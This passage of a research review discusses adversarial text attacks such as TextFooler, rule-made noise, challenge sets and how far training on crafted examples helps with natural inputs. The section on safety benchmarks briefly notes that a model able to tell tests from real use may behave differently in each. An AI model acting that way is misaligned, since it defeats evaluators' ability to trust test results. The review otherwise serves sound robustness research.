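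The workers rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the pass mark of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set. LanguageTool found more grammatical errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of GeneticAttack's. Many of these were errors that people seldom make. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", rose from 20 to 294, and cases of "to" before the wrong form of a verb rose from 2 to 123. A classifier trained on such text can learn these errors as patterns, although real reviews hardly ever contain them.

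For the fourth constraint, workers saw a shuffled mix of original film-review sentences and sentences altered by TextFooler, and guessed which were which. They were right 69.2% of the time. They labelled 57.0% of the altered sentences and 18.6% of the originals as computer-altered. Sentences that readers judge to be altered are therefore about 38 percentage points more common in TextFooler's output than in real reviews, and the true gap between the two distributions is at least that large.

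The team next built a stricter version of TextFooler, called TFAdjusted. It uses the same search, but raises the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, requires the altered sentence to score at least 0.98 for similarity to the original on a better encoder, and allows no new errors detected by LanguageTool. The team set both thresholds using crowd workers' ratings. Workers now rated preservation of meaning at about 4 on all three datasets, and their accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. Across five datasets, TextFooler had fooled BERT on 85% to 95% of inputs, but TFAdjusted fooled it on only 5% to 15%.

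Most of that fall came from the rule about individual words. On film-review sentences, TFAdjusted succeeded 10.6% of the time. Removing only the word rule raised this to 52.9%, removing only the sentence rule to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check to 11.6%. Most of TextFooler's successes thus relied on replacements that were not really synonyms. An attack's published success rate therefore partly reflects how far its designers allowed its examples to differ from real text. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but under identical rules GeneticAttack's search does slightly better (95.0% against 91.1% with the loose rules), while making over 40 times as many queries to the model.

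### Does a smaller gap make better training data?

Morris and colleagues also trained BERT on examples from both TextFooler and TFAdjusted. They used each method to attack all 9,595 sentences in the film-review training set, added the successful examples to the originals, and trained on each augmented set from five random starting points. TextFooler's examples lowered accuracy on ordinary test sentences, while TFAdjusted's raised it slightly.

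This fits the idea that examples closer to real text do less harm, but the evidence is weak. Morris and colleagues don't describe either effect as strong. The two sets also differed in size, with TextFooler producing 7,382 examples (43% of its training set) and the strict version only 825 (8%). The larger set might have done more damage even if its examples had been just as good. To separate quality from quantity, a researcher would have to train on 825 examples from each.

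Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had reported that training on TextFooler's output improved robustness. Morris and colleagues found that robustness varied considerably with the random starting point and between rounds of training. They suggest that Jin's team may have trained only one model per dataset and seen an improvement by chance.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

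Three years later, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) published a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, which surveyed 378 adults about texts altered by nine attacks that change whole words. All the texts were English film or service reviews of at most 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five untouched texts in random order, labelled each as positive or negative, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later, they saw four more altered texts beside their originals and reported any new grammatical errors.

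| Source of the text | Readers gave the original label | Readers judged it computer-altered | Readers saw new grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% |
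| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% |
| Untouched reviews | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |

Readers disagreed with the original label on 28% of the altered texts and 11% of the untouched ones, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement. For BAE and CLARE, agreement was only slightly better than chance on a task with two labels. A developer who added such texts to the training data under their original labels would add many wrong labels.

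Which attack is best depends on the measure. CLARE added the fewest grammatical errors but ranked joint last on preserving the label, probably in part because it uses a language model to choose words that fit the context, and both "dull" and "gripping" fit "a ___ film". Readers labelled TextFooler's texts about as accurately as the originals, but judged 61.5% of them computer-altered and saw new errors in half. TextFooler can therefore supply training examples whose labels are mostly correct but whose language is unlike that of real reviewers.

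Overall, the readers correctly identified 60.3% of the altered texts and 78.6% of the untouched ones. On balanced sets, that is an accuracy of about 69.5%, almost the same as the 69.2% in the 2020 study, although most of the attacks were new. The measured gap depends partly on the readers, since those with professional but non-native English spotted 64.6% of the altered texts, while native speakers and people with limited English each spotted less than 58%.

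Participants rated each text's clarity from 1 to 4, and altered texts averaged 2.60, compared with 3.44 for unaltered ones. They judged 86.8% of the least clear altered texts to be computer-altered, but only 25.5% of the clearest, close to the 21.4% for real reviews. Some crafted examples therefore pass as natural, and a developer could select only those for training, but the training set would be much smaller.

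Dyrmishi and colleagues also ran LanguageTool on the altered texts. It found errors in 17.7% of them, while people reported new errors in 40.6%, so a filter based on LanguageTool would let through many texts that readers consider faulty.

The averages depend on how the researchers chose the texts. They sampled evenly across the share of words changed, up to 40%, rather than in the proportions each attack produces. Suspicion rose with the number of changed words, so an attack that usually makes small changes would look more natural in practice than in this study. We also can't generalize the results to other tasks or to more formal writing, such as news.

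### Adversarial images and the data manifold

A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 values, and almost every combination of them is meaningless speckle. Suppose a program draws the letter A and lets us vary its position, slant, size and angle. As we change these few settings, the image changes smoothly and traces out a thin curved surface in the 784-dimensional space of possible images. This surface is the data manifold for that letter. The manifold assumption is that real images of other kinds also lie on or near such a surface, even though nobody knows what the corresponding settings are.

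The experiments in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* began with a known surface, or manifold, because an adversarial image's distance from an unknown one is difficult to measure. The researchers made a dataset called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, using a program that shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter according to six numbers. They trained a classifier on these images and attacked it with the projected gradient descent method of Mądry and colleagues. For each adversarial image, they kept the letter and typeface fixed and searched for the six numbers that brought the program's output as close to it as possible. They took the remaining distance between the two images as the adversarial image's distance from the manifold.

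The point on the manifold closest to an adversarial example was almost always the original image, so the distance to the manifold was about the size of the adversarial change. If the change had run partly along the manifold, another point would have been closer. The change must therefore be almost perpendicular to the manifold.

The team had no program that draws the images in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, so they approximated the surface around each picture by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours. The distance of adversarial images from this surface again roughly equalled the size of the change. Some background pixels are black in every real image, so an attack that lightens them produces an image that never occurs in the data. Stutz, Hein and Schiele report in *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that on Fashion-MNIST,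 a set of small pictures of clothing, adversarial images were also clearly further from the approximate surface than ordinary test images. A different attack gave a similar result on letters and handwriting.

They also explain why gradient attacks should behave this way. A well-trained classifier has a loss close to zero on real images. If the loss is constant along the manifold near an image, the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, must point straight off the manifold, and the attack follows it. The argument fails wherever the classifier still makes mistakes on realistic images, and an attack there can succeed without leaving the manifold.

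Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples by changing the variables that generate an image instead of its pixels. For datasets where these variables were unknown, they used a generative model that had learned substitutes. The resulting changes are ones a person might make, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. Where the generative model was good, they lay about as far from the manifold as test images did. For photographs of faces, the model was poor, and most of the supposedly on-manifold examples did not look realistic.

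Ordinary noise also moves images off the manifold, so leaving it does not by itself distinguish an attack. Only 6 of the 784 directions in FONTS run along the manifold, so a random change would point almost entirely away from it. Real cameras add noise, so photographs in use can also lie slightly off the manifold. The experiments establish that adversarial images lie outside the clean data, but researchers would have to compare them with noisy real photographs to find out whether they also lie outside the noisy data a deployed model receives.

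Human ratings of adversarial images are scarce. In a pilot study by Zhao and colleagues, people compared digits altered using a generative model with digits altered by the one-step gradient method, and found the generative model's changes more natural 78% of the time. The study used only 20 digits, with 13 responses to each question. People said the altered digits looked handwritten in 88% of responses when the target was a weak classifier (90.45% accurate), but in 71% when it was a stronger one (98.71%) that took larger changes to fool. This drop hinted at the trade-off that TFAdjusted later showed for text.

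### Safety benchmarks and ordinary queries

Developers use AdvBench and HarmBench, collections of 520 and 400 prompts, to test whether a language model will produce harmful output. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (July 2026) compared these prompts with 9,089 opening messages drawn at random from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company, but all the datasets are available to other researchers, so they can check the result.

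Kaur represented each prompt in two ways: as counts of words and word pairs, with more weight on rare ones, and with a neural sentence encoder. By word counts, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. With the sentence encoder, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055. By both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries.

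These are the first and third averages in the formula for MMD. The comparison doesn't include the second, the average similarity of real queries to one another. The two sets differ whatever its value. If the similarities are average cosines, the squared discrepancy is at least $0.18 - 2 \times 0.057 = 0.066$, because the missing average cannot be negative. But real queries range from recipes to computer code, so two random ones may have little in common. If their average similarity is also about 0.06, a benchmark prompt is as close to a typical real query as another real query is. The threefold ratio would then show that benchmark prompts cover a narrow range, not that they are unusually far from real queries.

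Kaur also calculated MMD itself and a second measure, sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two sets of inputs along 500 random directions. Both measures separated the benchmarks from the real queries. However, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). By these measures, the shift for a model trained on one benchmark would be about as large on the other benchmark as on real queries.

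A perfect benchmark score does not limit the rate of harm in real use unless something links the distribution of benchmark inputs to that of real inputs. Kaur shows this with an extreme case, in which a model gives harmful answers to only one kind of request. If that kind is almost absent from the benchmark but makes up nearly all real traffic, the model can pass every test and still do harm almost every time it is used. A model that can tell tests from real use may also behave differently in each.

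These distances apply only to ordinary use. A deployed model also receives deliberate attacks, some in other languages, in code or as role-play, and LMSYS-Chat-1M does not represent these. Kaur stresses that a benchmark could be far from everyday queries but close to real attacks, as its designers intend. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of none and considers building one more urgent than adding prompts to existing benchmarks.

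## Experiments with rule-made text: spelling noise and sentence templates

To measure how much performance a model loses because crafted text differs from real text, researchers have to train it on crafted text and test it on real text. Text made by simple rules suits these experiments because researchers can change one rule and keep everything else fixed. The two clearest results are about misspelled words in machine translation, and they conflict.

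### Scrambled letters and real misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, worked with transcripts of TED talks in French, German and Czech, which their models translated into English. They altered the transcripts with four rules, shown here on the word "noise":

- **Swap** exchanges two neighbouring letters but keeps the first and last in place ("nosie").
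- **Middle scrambling** shuffles all the letters between the first and the last ("nisoe").
- **Full scrambling** shuffles the whole word ("iones").
- **Keyboard error** replaces one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

Each rule applied to every word, except that swaps and middle scrambling need at least four letters.

They also collected real misspellings. The French ones came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German ones from Wikipedia and texts by language learners, and the Czech ones from essays by non-native speakers. They then replaced every word in the talks that had a recorded misspelling with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. This changed 41% of the words in the French test set, 40% in the German and 51% in the Czech.

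The errors are real, but a program placed them. It misspells two words in five, which hardly anyone does, and it picks each misspelling at random, so a rare one is as likely as a common one. The test covers the form of natural errors but not how often people make them or in which sentences.

Belinkov and Bisk then trained a translation model that builds up each word from its letters, replacing the clean training text with a noisy version. They measured the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. These are the French scores:

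| Training text | Clean test | Full scrambling | Keyboard errors | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Full scrambling | 39.53 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Keyboard errors | 38.49 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Scrambling and keyboard errors | 39.23 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Real misspellings | 28.77 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
| All three | 36.97 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

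Training on noise greatly improved scores on text with the same kind of noise. A model trained on keyboard errors scored 38.88 on new text with keyboard errors, up from 8.26. But on real misspellings, it scored slightly lower than the model trained on clean text. Rule-made noise alone raised scores on real misspellings by at most 1.3 points in French and 1.6 in German, and no rule or combination of rules raised them in Czech.

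The high score after training on real misspellings is less impressive because the training and test errors came from the same list. Many of the test misspellings had already appeared in training, so this too is close to a same-kind test. The model also lost almost 14 points on clean text, probably because the program had replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling, so the training text rarely contained those words spelled correctly.

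Belinkov and Bisk read about 40 of the German errors to find out how the two kinds of noise differ. In 34%, the writer had spelled the word as it sounds, and in 32% had left out a letter, as in "Babysiter". The rest included wrong verb endings, extra letters and swapped keys. None of the four rules removes a letter or imitates pronunciation.

### Missing letters and milder noise

Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, repeated the experiment with the same three languages and similar lists of real errors, but obtained a substantial gain. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four errors: losing a letter, gaining a random letter, having a letter replaced at random, or having two neighbouring letters swapped. The program drew new noise for each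 pass through the data. Real misspellings appeared only in the test.

The team varied the chance that a word with a recorded misspelling would be replaced by it. The table gives the change in BLEU from training on noise, with the share of words that were misspelled in brackets:

| Chance of replacement | German | French | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.67 (0%) | +0.33 (0%) | −0.39 (0%) |
| 6.25% | +0.22 (2.4%) | +1.15 (3.3%) | −0.12 (1.6%) |
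| 25% | +3.39 (9.7%) | +3.59 (13.5%) | +0.60 (6.1%) |
| 100% | +10.85 (39.4%) | +7.95 (53.7%) | +2.27 (24.5%) |

At the highest rate, misspellings cut the German score of the model trained on clean text from 34.20 to 12.49. Training on noise raised the score to 23.34, recovering half of the loss. It recovered 28% of the loss for French and 21% for Czech. The Czech result may be weaker because the misspellings come from learners, who often choose the wrong inflection or consonant, and random letter changes seldom imitate those errors.

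The gains are much smaller at rates closer to ordinary writing. If we interpolate linearly between neighbouring rows, training on noise starts to help at about 1.8% misspelled words in German and 2.3% in Czech. These thresholds are rough, because Karpukhin and colleagues treat changes of less than one point as fluctuations. Still, a service whose users write carefully would gain little.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the earlier failure mainly to the lack of deletion and insertion. They support this with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. On German text with the maximum rate of real errors, the score was 12.49 without any training noise and 23.34 with the full mixture.

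| Type of noise | Trained on this type alone | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion matters most by either measure. Without it, the mixture gains 2.5 points instead of 10.9. The team conjectures that deletion and insertion change the distances between letters, so a network that detects letter patterns at fixed spacings has to become more tolerant of changes in spacing. The result also fits the German errors that Belinkov and Bisk examined. A third of them were omissions, and some phonetic misspellings also drop a letter, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem".

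But the ablation does not recreate the earlier experiment, because it includes no model trained only on swaps and substitutions. Its results for swaps alone also disagree with the older ones. Karpukhin and colleagues swapped letters in 10% of the training words and gained 1.55 points on real German errors, while Belinkov and Bisk swapped letters in every word that was long enough and lost 0.65 points. The lack of deletions cannot explain that difference, because neither model was trained on them.

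The studies also differed in how much of the text they altered, whether the noise changed during training, and network design. Any of these could have contributed. The ablation has a similar problem, because the models trained on one type of noise had only a quarter as many altered words as the model trained on the full mixture. Isolating the effect of deletion would require adding it to Belinkov and Bisk's training text and changing nothing else.

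### Reddit posts

Karpukhin and colleagues also tested their method on posts from Reddit, a discussion site, without adding any errors. On this fully natural text, the gain disappeared. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French.

The researchers call this finding preliminary because they did not try many kinds of noise, but offer a plausible explanation. The posts contain fairly few misspellings but differ from edited text in other ways, such as new words, emoticons, looser grammar and deliberate short forms like "catho" for "catholique". A model that has learned to handle one missing letter will not necessarily recognize a word that has lost half its letters.

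*Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) describes two methods for imitating social media text more directly. One inserts types of noise that earlier research had found in such text. The other, back-translation, uses a model trained to produce sentences in the noisy style. The paper reports that a standard translation system then lost less quality on naturally noisy text. This result is compatible with the one from Reddit if training noise helps only when it resembles the particular way the real text departs from standard language.

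### Distractor sentences

Rules can also produce whole sentences. Researchers often use such rules to build a challenge set, a test set designed to probe one known weakness. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) built one for SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph.

Their program, AddSent, adds a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it. If the question asks which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the program changes some of the details, such as turning "Super Bowl XXXIII" into "Champ Bowl XXXIV". It then picks a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list, here the name Jeff Dean, and combines it with the altered question to make a statement about a quarterback of that name. Paid workers correct the grammar, and the program puts the sentence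 at the end of the paragraph.

Across 16 published systems, the average F1 score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, mostly because AddSent counts the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, and people make occasional slips whatever the paragraph contains. When only one added sentence was tested per paragraph, people scored 89.2.

Jia and Liang then generated a distractor for every training example, without the grammar correction, and trained the BiDAF system on the original and altered paragraphs together. The training worked by the usual standard, raising BiDAF's score on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4 while barely changing its score on ordinary paragraphs (75.8 to 75.1).

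Jia and Liang also changed AddSent in two superficial ways. They placed the distractor at the start of the paragraph and used a different list of fake answers, with Charles Babbage in place of Jeff Dean. On this version the retrained system scored 39.2 and the ordinary one 34.3, a gain of only 4.9 points, compared with 35.6 on the original AddSent. They concluded that the retrained system had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers.

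Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, tested that explanation by removing both clues. They put each distractor at a random place in the paragraph and drew the fake answers from the many real answers in SQuAD. Distractors appeared in 20% of the training examples. They used a stronger system than BiDAF, with these F1 scores:

| Training data | Ordinary paragraphs | Distractor at end | Distractor at start | Random place | At start, new fake answers |
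|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With varied distractors | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

Training with varied distractors lowered the score on the original attack by less than three points and raised it by about 30 on the version with a new position and new fake answers. Most of the improvement came from varying the position. In a separate comparison, replacing the fixed fake answers with varied ones raised the score on new fake answers only from 73.65 to 77.06. Systems did worse on the position they weren't trained on, whether that was the start or the end. One trained with distractors at the start scored 79.81 on that position and 60.22 on distractors at the end.

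These results confirm that Jia and Liang's system had relied on clues from the generator. They don't show that Wang and Bansal's system would do better on naturally confusing paragraphs, such as a biography that mentions two cities and two dates, because all of Wang and Bansal's distractors came from variants of the same program. Their system's scores on ordinary paragraphs fell by about one point, but adding information about synonyms and antonyms removed most of that loss.

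### Word order

Rule-made tests also exist for natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were using a shortcut, answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever the first contains all of its words. This shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one for "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

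Among the 392,702 sentence pairs in the MultiNLI training set, the team found 2,158 that support the shortcut and only 261 that contradict it. Training on this set therefore does little to steer a model away from the shortcut, and a test set drawn from the same source will hardly reveal the fault.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" introduced HANS, a challenge set that tests whether models rely on the shortcut of assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made up of its words. HANS has 30 templates that test this shortcut and two narrower versions of it. The shortcuts give the right answer for half of the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. Each template was filled with different nouns and verbs to produce 1,000 sentence pairs. BERT scored 84.1% on MultiNLI but 0% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object. On the templates where the shortcuts fail, most of the four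 tested models' scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs, made from the templates used for HANS, to the training data. BERT now did very well on HANS and had 84.4% accuracy on MultiNLI. Two of the other models lost accuracy on MultiNLI, and one fell from 72.4% to 66.0%. Because the training and test pairs shared templates, the models might simply have memorized those patterns.

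So the team withheld some templates from training and tested on those. BERT did well on withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". It scored 0% on withheld passive examples in which the second sentence follows from the first. The training data still contained passive examples in which the second sentence does not follow, and BERT had probably learned to treat the passive as a sign of that answer.

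The team also tested BERT on another research group's set of comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" implies the reverse. This set uses different words from HANS and a construction that HANS lacks. BERT improved greatly on the short sentences but only a little on the long ones, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short. This set was also made by rules, but the improvement extended beyond the templates used for training.

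Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) needed far fewer examples in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They swapped the subject and object in sentences from MultiNLI. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which they labeled as not following from the original. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to about 297,000 ordinary ones.

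With the largest set of new examples, accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer rose from 28% to 73%, while accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 84%. On HANS pairs that swap subject and object, the models scored only 53% after training on 101 new examples, but 100% after training on 405. Accuracy also rose on constructions that the new examples did not contain, from 33% to 83% on sentences with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases.

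Min and colleagues believe that BERT had already learned about subjects and objects from its general training on text, but that MultiNLI had not taught it to use this knowledge. A few hundred added examples were then enough to teach it to do so. Accuracy on passive sentences, however, reached only 13% with the best method and 1% when the added examples were themselves passive, so BERT may lack the knowledge needed for them.

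Neither team tested on natural sentences in which word order matters. The unchanged MultiNLI accuracy is little evidence of how the models handle such sentences, because the 261 contradicting cases make up less than 0.07% of the MultiNLI training set. If the test set is similar, a model that learned to handle all such cases would gain less than 0.1 percentage points in accuracy.

### Inoculation by fine-tuning

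If a model fails a challenge set, the fault may lie in the model or in its training data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to tell. They took a trained model, trained it a little further on a small number of challenge examples, and tested it again on the original test set and on new challenge examples. They described three outcomes:

- **The model now does well on both.** The original training data probably lacked variety, and the model could learn the missing pattern easily.
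- **Neither score changes.** The challenge has exposed a weakness in the model itself, which cannot adapt even after seeing examples.
- **The original score falls, whether or not the challenge score rises.** The challenge data conflict with the original data in some way. The mix of labels may differ, or one of the two may contain artificial clues that the other lacks.

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" applies its method to five challenge sets for natural language inference and to Jia and Liang's distractors. Two of the sets add a meaningless phrase to the second sentence, either "and true is true" or "and false is not true". On each of these two, one model closed over 90% of the gap after training on only 100 examples, less than 0.03% the size of its original training set, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed high.

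Neither model improved much on misspelled sentences, even when Liu and colleagues gave one of them access to individual letters. Under their method, this would count as a weakness of the model. That conclusion calls for some caution, because Belinkov and Bisk's translation model learned to handle every kind of noise after training on hundreds of thousands of altered sentences. The tasks and networks differ, but failing to learn from a few hundred examples does not prove that a model cannot learn from many more. Liu and colleagues note that the amount of challenge data might affect the conclusion.

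The third outcome occurred with a set of sentence pairs about numbers. One model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on the original test set fell substantially. The model probably did not learn arithmetic from so few examples. In 35% of the pairs, the second sentence contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those pairs had the label "neutral". Three simple rules could label over 80% of the set correctly.

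Jia and Liang's distractors had the same effect. After training on 400 examples, BiDAF had closed more than 60% of the gap but lost about 7% on ordinary paragraphs. Liu and colleagues had continued training the system on altered paragraphs alone. Jia and Liang, who trained it from scratch on original and altered paragraphs together, saw almost no such loss. Keeping original examples in the training data probably prevents much of the loss.

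*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) inoculates a model that checks statements against tables of facts by training it on 100 to 300 challenge examples. Training on counterfactual tables improved accuracy on other counterfactual tables but lowered it on the original test sets. Inoculation tests a model only on challenge examples of the same kind and on clean examples, so it can reveal why a challenge set is hard but not whether training on it helps with natural inputs.

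### Why some of the training transferred

A model tends to learn the easiest solution that fits its training data, and that solution differed between the studies. A model trained on AddSent examples could ignore the last sentence, but this stopped working once Wang and Bansal varied the position of the added sentence. In Min and colleagues' examples, the two sentences contained almost the same words, so the model could get the label right only by attending to word order, which also matters in other constructions.

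Belinkov and Bisk's analysis suggests a similar explanation for why training on scrambled letters failed. After training on full scrambling, their network gave nearly equal weight to letters in every position, so it treated a word roughly as an unordered collection of letters. This is a sensible way to read "iones" as "noise", but it discards letter order, which is useful for recognizing a word with one letter missing.

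Naturalness seems to matter less here than it did for synonym attacks. Min and colleagues did not try to keep their sentences plausible, and one of them reads "A lot of noise made the carriage". Some labels were also wrong, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller also met the buyer. The examples still helped on new constructions and did not measurably hurt performance on MultiNLI. Shuffling all the words at random and assigning random labels did not help, because those examples contain no information about which word orders change the meaning.

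The successful studies also used moderate amounts of crafted text. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of words intact, Wang and Bansal kept 80% of their examples free of distractors, and Min and colleagues added less than half a percent to their training data. None of these studies varied the amount enough to show that moderation caused the success. Adding HANS-like pairs lowered the accuracy of two models on MultiNLI, even though the pairs made up only about 7% of the augmented training set.

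Most of the successful experiments also used test data generated by another set of rules. Among the experiments that augmented the training data, only those on spelling used errors made by people, and their gain disappeared on Reddit posts.

### Typing errors and current language models

These experiments used models from 2017 to 2020, most of them trained for a single task. Misspelled text often reduced their performance severely. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) cites a 2021 study in which RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, lost 33% of its accuracy when classifying artificially misspelled text.

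Large models lose much less translation quality to spelling errors, even without special training. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared small translation models with larger ones and with OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5. On clean text translated from English to French, all scored between 87.7 and 88.9 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. They estimated that with a keyboard error in every word, a small model would lose about 73 points, two larger open models would lose 25 and 27, and GPT-3.5 would lose only 8.

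Two multilingual models of similar size, with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, responded very differently to swapped letters, and one did nearly as badly as the small model, so size alone does not explain the difference. Peters and Martins also found that models that cope well with synthetic errors translate social media text better. The models differ in many ways, so this comparison does not show that training on synthetic errors would produce the same benefit. Peters and Martins called this an open question, on which earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions.

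Newer language models still lose accuracy when text contains typing errors. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that larger models handle inserted errors better than smaller ones but are still affected. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on arithmetic, programming and multiple-choice questions. In a separate test of two of these models, accuracy hardly changed until about 12% of the words contained an error. On one set of arithmetic problems, accuracy had fallen by 30 to 40 points when every word contained an error.

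Noise in real text may well exceed 12%. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) cites a 2014 study in which about a quarter of the words in text messages had nonstandard spellings. That figure presumably includes deliberate abbreviations, which can affect a model differently from typos. The same paper cites 2026 work in which errors in 10% of words were enough to lower performance, so the safe level of noise seems to vary with the model and the task.

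Hu and colleagues also compared two kinds of substitution that differ only in realism. Replacing a letter with a keyboard neighbour lowered accuracy by 3.07 points, and replacing it with a random letter lowered accuracy by 3.61. The difference is statistically significant but small, so testing these models with random letters would only slightly overestimate the damage from keyboard slips.

However, Hu and colleagues compared two simulations and collected no real typing errors. None of their six typing rules drops a letter, although missing letters made up about a third of Belinkov and Bisk's German sample and gave Karpukhin and colleagues their largest gain. It is therefore uncertain how well even the more realistic rule represents what users type.

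It is also still unclear whether training on simulated errors now helps models handle real ones. Hu and colleagues report that light additional training did not remove the accuracy losses from their simulated errors, but letting a model reason at greater length before answering recovered almost all of the accuracy lost to typing errors. If that holds for real typing, developers of reasoning models may have less need for noisy training data. But even if a model loses little accuracy to either kind of error, training on one kind may still not help with the other, so greater robustness alone does not show that the old gap has closed.

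Other researchers have tried to make simulated errors more realistic. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) introduces a program that generates typos based on each language's keyboard layout and the habits of ten-finger typing, and human judges checked that its errors were realistic. For *Automatic Correction of Writing Anomalies in Hausa Texts* (2025), researchers measured misspellings in Hausa posts on Twitter, then adjusted their artificial noise until its statistics were close to those of the posts. The final Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure that is zero for identical distributions, was 0.14.

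Rules designed for alphabets may miss the most common errors in other writing systems. Many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word in Latin letters and choosing from the characters offered, so a mistake can produce a correctly written but wrong word. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that most research on typing errors has used English, and describes a Chinese benchmark called READIN that includes both these input mistakes and speech recognition errors.

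## Experiments in which people write examples against a model

A rule can only produce the errors its designer thought of, but a person writing against a live model can try anything and sees immediately whether an attempt worked. These examples take longer to write and check than ordinary ones, so a developer needs to know whether training on them improves a model more than training on the same number of examples written without access to a model.

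### A randomised experiment

Comparing existing datasets cannot show whether writing examples against a model makes them better training data, because datasets written this way usually also differ from ordinary ones in their source texts, instructions, pay, workers and size. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of these differences by assigning workers to their tasks at random.

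Each worker read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about the passage and highlighted the answers in it. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, which has a similar design, and a control group saw no model. All three groups worked from the same pool of 10,000 passages for a base pay of $0.75 per passage, and workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. Workers were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should not differ systematically in skill or care. Any consistent difference between their questions must come from the model and the bonus for fooling it.

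The 741 question writers produced more than 150,000 questions, from which the team built training sets of equal size. They first took every question that had fooled BERT. For each passage those questions covered, they then drew the same number at random from all the BERT group's questions, successful or not, and the same number from the control group's. This gave three sets of about 11,300 questions on the same passages. The random sample from the BERT group makes it possible to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. The team built three more sets in the same way for ELECTRA.

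They trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set. The table gives the results for RoBERTa with the sets based on BERT, as the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference.

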